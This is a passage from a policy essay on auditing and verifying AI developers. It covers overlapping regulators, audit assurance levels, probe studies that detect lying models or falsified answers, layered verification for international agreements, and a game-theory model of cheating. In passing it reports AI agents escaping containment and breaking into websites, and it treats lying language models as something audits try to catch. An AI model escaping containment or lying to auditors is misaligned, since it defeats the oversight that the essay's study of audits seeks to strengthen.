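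A company also gains less by satisfying one of these authorities than Iraq could gain by satisfying one permanent member of the Security Council. The White House cannot veto a request from Brussels, and California sued OpenAI seven weeks after the accord, despite having a large financial interest in the industry. The state attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an August report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

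Congress is the exception, because it can override state laws. A developer that wants to be free of California's rules may do better to persuade Congress to override them than to satisfy California Attorney General Rob Bonta.

### The case against overlapping demands

Brussels sent OpenAI questions about the Hugging Face attack, and California subpoenaed and sued the company over the same attack. A coalition of 42 state attorneys general also subpoenaed OpenAI over its treatment of users and their data (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*). Each authority sets its own questions and deadlines. Engineers who answer them have less time to fix the underlying problems.

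The American scheme also covers a model only if it does well enough on a classified test of hacking ability, while Europe's extra duties depend on a wider set of risks. A developer may not know in advance whether the American scheme will cover its model. In December 2026, several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also signed the ten Dumfries House Principles after talks that began with a meeting with King Charles, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The principles do not help much if each government still checks compliance differently.

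Suppose, hypothetically, that five authorities each require an audit that costs 10 units. Separate audits would cost 50. If four-fifths of the work is the same each time, doing that work once would cost 8 and the five short additions would cost 2 each, for a total of 18. The saving matters most to small companies, which have fewer staff to spare. The 42 attorneys general made a similar saving by sending one subpoena.

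Sharing an audit also has a drawback, because all five authorities would miss anything the common auditor missed, whereas separate audits give them several chances to notice it. A shared audit would also have to include each authority's hardest questions. If governments instead agreed to ask only the questions none of them disputed, companies would save money by disclosing less.

### One strict authority

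A company may find it cheaper to follow the strictest rules everywhere than to operate differently in each country. Lawyers call this the Brussels effect when the strict rules come from the EU. The effect should be fairly strong for AI, because a developer usually trains one model and sells it in many countries. If the EU requires better security around that model, customers in Australia benefit as well.

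Whether Europe's strict rules protect people elsewhere depends on the cost of compliance. Suppose a developer earns 20 in Europe and 80 elsewhere, and following Europe's rules everywhere would cost 10. If a separate European version would cost 15, the developer will follow the rules everywhere. If a separate version would cost 5, the developer will make one, and only Europeans will benefit. If each option would cost 25, the developer will leave Europe, and the rules will protect nobody elsewhere.

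OpenAI has its headquarters in California, so a court order there on how the company trains and tests its models would affect every country where it sells them. OpenAI could not avoid the order by withdrawing one product from sale.

The effects of strict conduct rules cross borders more easily than information does. If OpenAI improves its containment to satisfy Europe, its agents are also less likely to break into an Australian website. But if it gives the AI Office a confidential account of how its agents escaped, the Australian government won't see that account unless the office shares it or OpenAI provides it separately.

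## Proposed AI audits and inspections, and how they handle partial refusal

Researchers have proposed several ways to examine AI developers more thoroughly than any company or government does now. Most of the proposals describe in detail what inspectors could learn with full access, but include much less about cases where a developer or state grants only partial access.

### Four levels of assurance

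Brundage and colleagues use a four-level scale for audits. Higher levels need more access and cost more, though the cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | What auditors would get | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks or a few months testing one system from outside, plus some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
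| 2, moderate | Months with one or more systems, some view of their inner workings, internal records, staff interviews | Problems in areas they did not sample, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years, full access to all models, authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous checks of hardware and records by several independent teams, with inspections at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

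Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought the third might become possible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

Auditors at the second level assume that the areas they sample are representative, but they can't assume this if the company chose which systems to close to them. Their findings about the open systems may still hold, but they learn little about the company as a whole. A third-level audit fails if even one area is closed, because auditors need the authority to look anywhere. Anthropic refused to show METR the architecture of its models, so an audit on those terms would probably fall below the third level.

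Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to list whatever the auditors left out and why, including any denial of access. They say that if a company refuses access without adequate justification, auditors should treat the refusal as evidence against the company (an "adverse inference"). They cite financial auditing standards as a precedent, and want independent mediators or arbitrators to settle disputes.

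An adverse inference goes further than the IAEA did in November 2026, when it neither accused Iran nor cleared it. Such an inference would remove much of the benefit of refusing selectively, but it can be wrong. Iraq withheld evidence in 2002 and 2003 although it had no stockpiles left to hide. It therefore matters who decides whether a justification is adequate, because an auditor that hopes the company will rehire it has a reason to accept a poor one.

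### Whether data or computing power can replace access

A company that refuses one kind of access might offer auditors more of something else. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured when such a trade works. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job. They varied how much of the audited model each probe could access, how many queries it could use, and its size, which represented the auditor's computing power. Probes with the least access received only the model's answers. Greater access added the model's internal calculations, one layer at a time.

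The results differed by task:

- Fairness: the probe estimated how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups. More queries and a larger probe helped most, while deeper access rarely helped much. The answers already contain the information this task requires.
- Manipulation: the probe tried to catch a developer who reported the model's response to a different query from the one the auditor had asked. A probe that saw only the model's final predictions did no better than guessing, however many queries it had and however large it was.
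- Lying: the probe judged whether a language model's reply was a lie, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 3,000 transcripts and no view of the model's internal layers, it averaged 0.90. With only 100 transcripts and a view of the layer nearest the output, it averaged 0.92. With that layer and all 3,000 transcripts, it reached 0.98.

In a fairness audit, a company could refuse internal access and offer more queries instead without weakening the audit much. But extra queries wouldn't help if the company were falsifying its answers, and a company doing that has the most to gain from offering them. Auditors usually can't tell whether a company is falsifying its answers, so they need some internal access before they have any grounds for suspicion.

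These exchange rates may not hold in real audits. The first two tasks used small classifiers that the researchers had built. The third used four language models with up to 72 billion parameters, but tested them on a standard set of conversations. The researchers also knew which replies were lies and could train their probes on them. On kinds of lie left out of the training data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 even with full access and the most data, and for one kind of lie more access lowered the score.

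The study also leaves out documents and interviews, and extra queries are a poor substitute for them. Goyal and colleagues point out that the outside reviewers of the Hugging Face attack had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. More computing power would not have let the reviewers go beyond those questions.

### Six layers of verification

States that agreed to limit AI could use several methods at once, so that inspectors would not depend on any one of them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance by itself:

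- security features inside AI chips that record what the chips do
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure such things as the chips' power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- intelligence gathering by governments

The layers cover only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. Developers and data centre owners would first declare their chips and how they used them. Inspectors would then check four claims: that the declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that the declared data centres did no other large-scale work, and that nobody had a hidden data centre. A cheat would exploit the check least likely to catch them, so the regime would be about as strong as its weakest check.

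A state can do more damage by closing one site to every layer of verification than by rejecting one layer everywhere. Suppose a regime uses three layers that need the state's cooperation, each with an independent 50% chance of detecting a violation. Together they detect 87.5% of violations. If the state rejects one layer everywhere, the other two still detect 75%. If it accepts all three but closes one large data centre to them, they detect nothing there, yet the state can still cite its acceptance of all three as proof of good faith. Only intelligence gathering, which needs no cooperation, might still reveal what the closed data centre was doing.

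Real layers would not be fully independent either. A government that could keep its staff loyal would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews. Baker and colleagues suggest having relevant employees regularly visit a building that the inspectors secure, for the same length of time each visit, so that nobody with something to report stands out. Such visits might have helped at OpenAI, where talking to outsiders became riskier after the dismissals of October 2026.

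They also hope to remove the most common excuse for refusing. An inspector's test could run on a secure computer that takes in a company's model and outputs only a small result, such as pass or fail. If both sides trusted the computer, the company could no longer object that the test would reveal its secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a version of this, but only on small systems outside commercial use. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could defeat the chip and sensor layers until much more research is done. The layers that rely on people are closer to ready, though nobody knows how well they would work against a state.

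They cover refusal in more detail than most proposals do. They suggest that governments could define a refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself and presume that it hides a worse one. For ambiguous evidence, they list steps of increasing severity: asking for clarification, investigating, applying more intrusive checks in one place, demanding that a group of chips stop running for a time, and imposing partial penalties. These steps would make it harder to get away with minor obstruction, as Iraq did, if the governments involved could agree on when to take each one.

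*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 IAEA tools with possible equivalents for AI and discusses three in detail. Independent researchers could build a public database of company announcements, scientific papers, leaks and shipping records without anyone's permission. Developers could also report voluntarily, but they could stop whenever they wanted. Itemised lists of the hardware in each data centre would require an international body with the power to demand them, and none exists. Refusal would harm the database least, but the database would also reveal the least, because it could contain only information that was already public.

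### Inspectors inside each other's laboratories

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the United States and China need no new technology to check each other. Under "whole-lab inspection", each would send inspectors into the other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would work alongside staff, question them, examine the hardware, and have read-only access to internal messages, code, work logs and records of computer use. They could then check, for example, whether a company was letting AI systems develop their own successors. To find hidden projects, governments would compare chipmakers' production and sales records with the chips at declared sites, and look at satellite images and electricity use.

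The obvious objection is that rivals would learn each other's secrets. The article answers that states can already steal most of these secrets through spies, cyberattacks or employees who change jobs. That may be true, but companies don't act as if they believe it. Anthropic, for example, made redactions to METR's November study, and Chinese government inspectors would see far more than that study's readers.

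AI Frontiers suggests that if either country refused access or later withdrew it, the other could slow that country's AI development with export controls, sabotage of key suppliers, or cyberattacks that corrupt the training of its models. These penalties might deter a complete refusal, but they fit partial refusal badly. Sabotage would look disproportionate if China opened every commercial laboratory but closed a military one, or if the United States withheld the code of one unreleased model. Export controls are easier to adjust, but the United States was already restricting sales of advanced chips to more than a dozen countries in 2025, according to Baker and colleagues, so it has fewer new restrictions left to threaten.

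Sabotage also undermines the inspections it is supposed to protect. An inspector who learns how a company trains its models also learns how to damage the training. If the inspector's government openly keeps sabotage as an option, the inspected state has a good reason to limit what inspectors see. Iran has given much the same reason for closing its nuclear sites to inspectors.

### The choice to join, follow or cheat

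A developer free to decline such a regime can join and follow the rules, join and secretly break them, or stay outside. The table compares these choices using a simple model with invented values.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| V₀ | Value of membership even if the regime covers nobody else | 10 |
| ΔV | Extra value of membership if the regime covers all frontier AI capacity | 50 |
| c | Share of frontier capacity that is inside the regime and credibly verified | 0.8 |
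| V | Total value of membership, V₀ + ΔV × c | 50 |
| C | Cost of following the rules | 20 |
| G | Additional gain from breaking them | 30 |
| H | Cost of hiding the violation | 10 |
| F | Loss from a sanction, such as a fine or a lost licence | 200 |
| p_cheat | Probability of a sanction for a developer that cheats | 0.30 |
| p_honest | Probability of a mistaken sanction for one that follows the rules | 0.05 |

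Staying outside is worth 0. The other two choices are worth:

- following: V − C − p_honest × F = 50 − 20 − 10 = 20
- cheating: V + G − H − p_cheat × F = 50 + 30 − 10 − 60 = 10

The payoffs from following the rules and from cheating both include V, so V doesn't affect the developer's choice. Following the rules is better for the developer when (p_cheat − p_honest) × F exceeds G + C − H. Here G + C − H is 40 and F is 200, so p_cheat must exceed p_honest by more than 0.2. The difference is 0.25, so the developer follows the rules.

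Raising F deters cheating but also makes mistaken sanctions harsher, which can drive honest developers away. With these numbers, F must be more than 160 to deter cheating and less than 600 to keep honest developers in. Better detection raises p_cheat and has no such drawback. Joining is worthwhile only if the regime covers more than 40% of frontier capacity.

The model leaves out open partial refusal. Suppose a developer joins, breaks the rules in one part of its business, and tells inspectors they may not look there. It spends nothing on hiding. If inspectors can never prove the violation, the developer avoids the sanction of 200 and loses only the penalty for refusing, R, so its payoff is V + G − R, or 80 − R. Following the rules is worth 20, so R must exceed 60 for following them to be the better choice. If R is only 20, the developer gets 60, which is more than it would get by either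 following the rules or cheating in secret.

A heavy penalty for refusal can keep honest developers from joining a regime. Suppose an honest developer would lose a trade secret worth 30 if it let inspectors in everywhere. Complying is then worth −10 to it and refusing is worth −41 if R is 61. Both are worse than staying outside, so it doesn't join. If managed access cut the loss from 30 to 5, complying would be worth 15 and the developer would join. A regime that punishes refusal severely therefore needs to give honest developers a safe way to comply.

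The model also treats the penalty F as given, but in practice several authorities may have to agree on it. If they agree on a sanction with probability *q*, the expected penalty for a detected violation is 200*q*, and complying is better for the developer than cheating only if *q* is above 0.8. A developer could push *q* below that level by making a minor concession to one authority, which would make cheating the better option even though inspectors were just as likely to detect it.

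The danger is smaller when each authority can act alone, as California and the European Commission can, because a lenient authority removes only its own share of F. But the loss can still matter. If two authorities could each impose a sanction of 100 and one dropped out, the gap in probabilities would have to exceed 0.4 instead of 0.2.

### Who did the inspecting in past treaties

In April 2026 about 60 arms control professionals, young researchers and students spent two days studying a treaty database kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues sorted 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements from 1959 to 2015 by who carried them out. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other under 58 of 61 mechanisms. In treaties among three or more states, they did so under 53%. A body created by the treaty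 handled another 26%, and an existing organisation handled 21%.

International bodies ran about a fifth of all the mechanisms, but they ran 9 of the 13 challenge mechanisms, which a party can use when it suspects a violation. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that an institution's credibility matters most when the parties are adversaries. They recommend starting with government oversight of AI companies under bilateral agreements and preparing an international inspectorate for later.

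The figures count what treaties provide for, not what inspectors did or found. Several mechanisms often come from one treaty, so the 99 are not independent cases. The number of treaties is also uncertain, since *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari gives it as 33 for the same 99 mechanisms.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that states have tended not to use formal challenge inspections when a great power backs the violator. They propose that unusual computing activity automatically trigger an inspection, so that no government has to make the accusation. An inspected state could then gain less by winning over a potential accuser. But if it turned the inspectors away, other governments would still have to agree on what to do next.

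*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored the agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification. One of the six factors was whether a party could delay or reject an inspection. START I, a treaty on American and Soviet nuclear weapons, came first with 58.69, and the team concluded that agreements among many states have weaker verification. That conclusion depends partly on weights the team chose, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran came fourth with 48.82 despite having several parties. Its strong provisions did not stop the United States from leaving or Iran from then withdrawing access.

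### Where the comparison with weapons fails

Arms inspectors usually deal with a government that nobody can take to court in its own country. An AI company has to obey domestic law, and a judge can order it to produce documents. Its refusal should therefore be easier to overcome than Iraq's or Iran's, if its government wants that. Under an international agreement, the government might not. A company could keep foreign inspectors out while its government claimed to be complying, and the inspectors would have to work out whether the two were acting together. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations on their territory, so that a government that stayed silent would itself come under suspicion.

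Software is also harder to account for than uranium or missiles. For thirteen years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left. A copy of a model could leave in someone's pocket or over a network, and the original would still be in place. A developer can show inspectors the original while someone runs a copy elsewhere, so opening a declared site proves less than it would for a stock of uranium. This is one reason Baker and colleagues would count chips, which are bulky, rather than models. Their method works only for activity large enough to need thousands of chips.

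AI developers would also have more grounds to dispute what inspectors may see. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, and a developer could challenge that judgement. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also estimate that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. Inspection rules would therefore need frequent revision, and developers could use each revision to negotiate something out of scope.

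An AI company that pays for an audit usually also chooses the auditor. Germany had to pay for the Allied inspectors of the 1920s, but the Allies chose them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to avoid relying heavily on one client. Other industries cap one client's share at 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees, but there may be too few frontier developers for a specialist auditor to stay below that. For third-level audits, Brundage and colleagues would require funding from a source other than the company being audited.

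Public funding would only partly solve the problem. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspector might therefore hope to work for the company under inspection. Brundage and colleagues propose a waiting period for people moving between auditors and developers, but they admit that a long one could rule out too many of the few qualified people.
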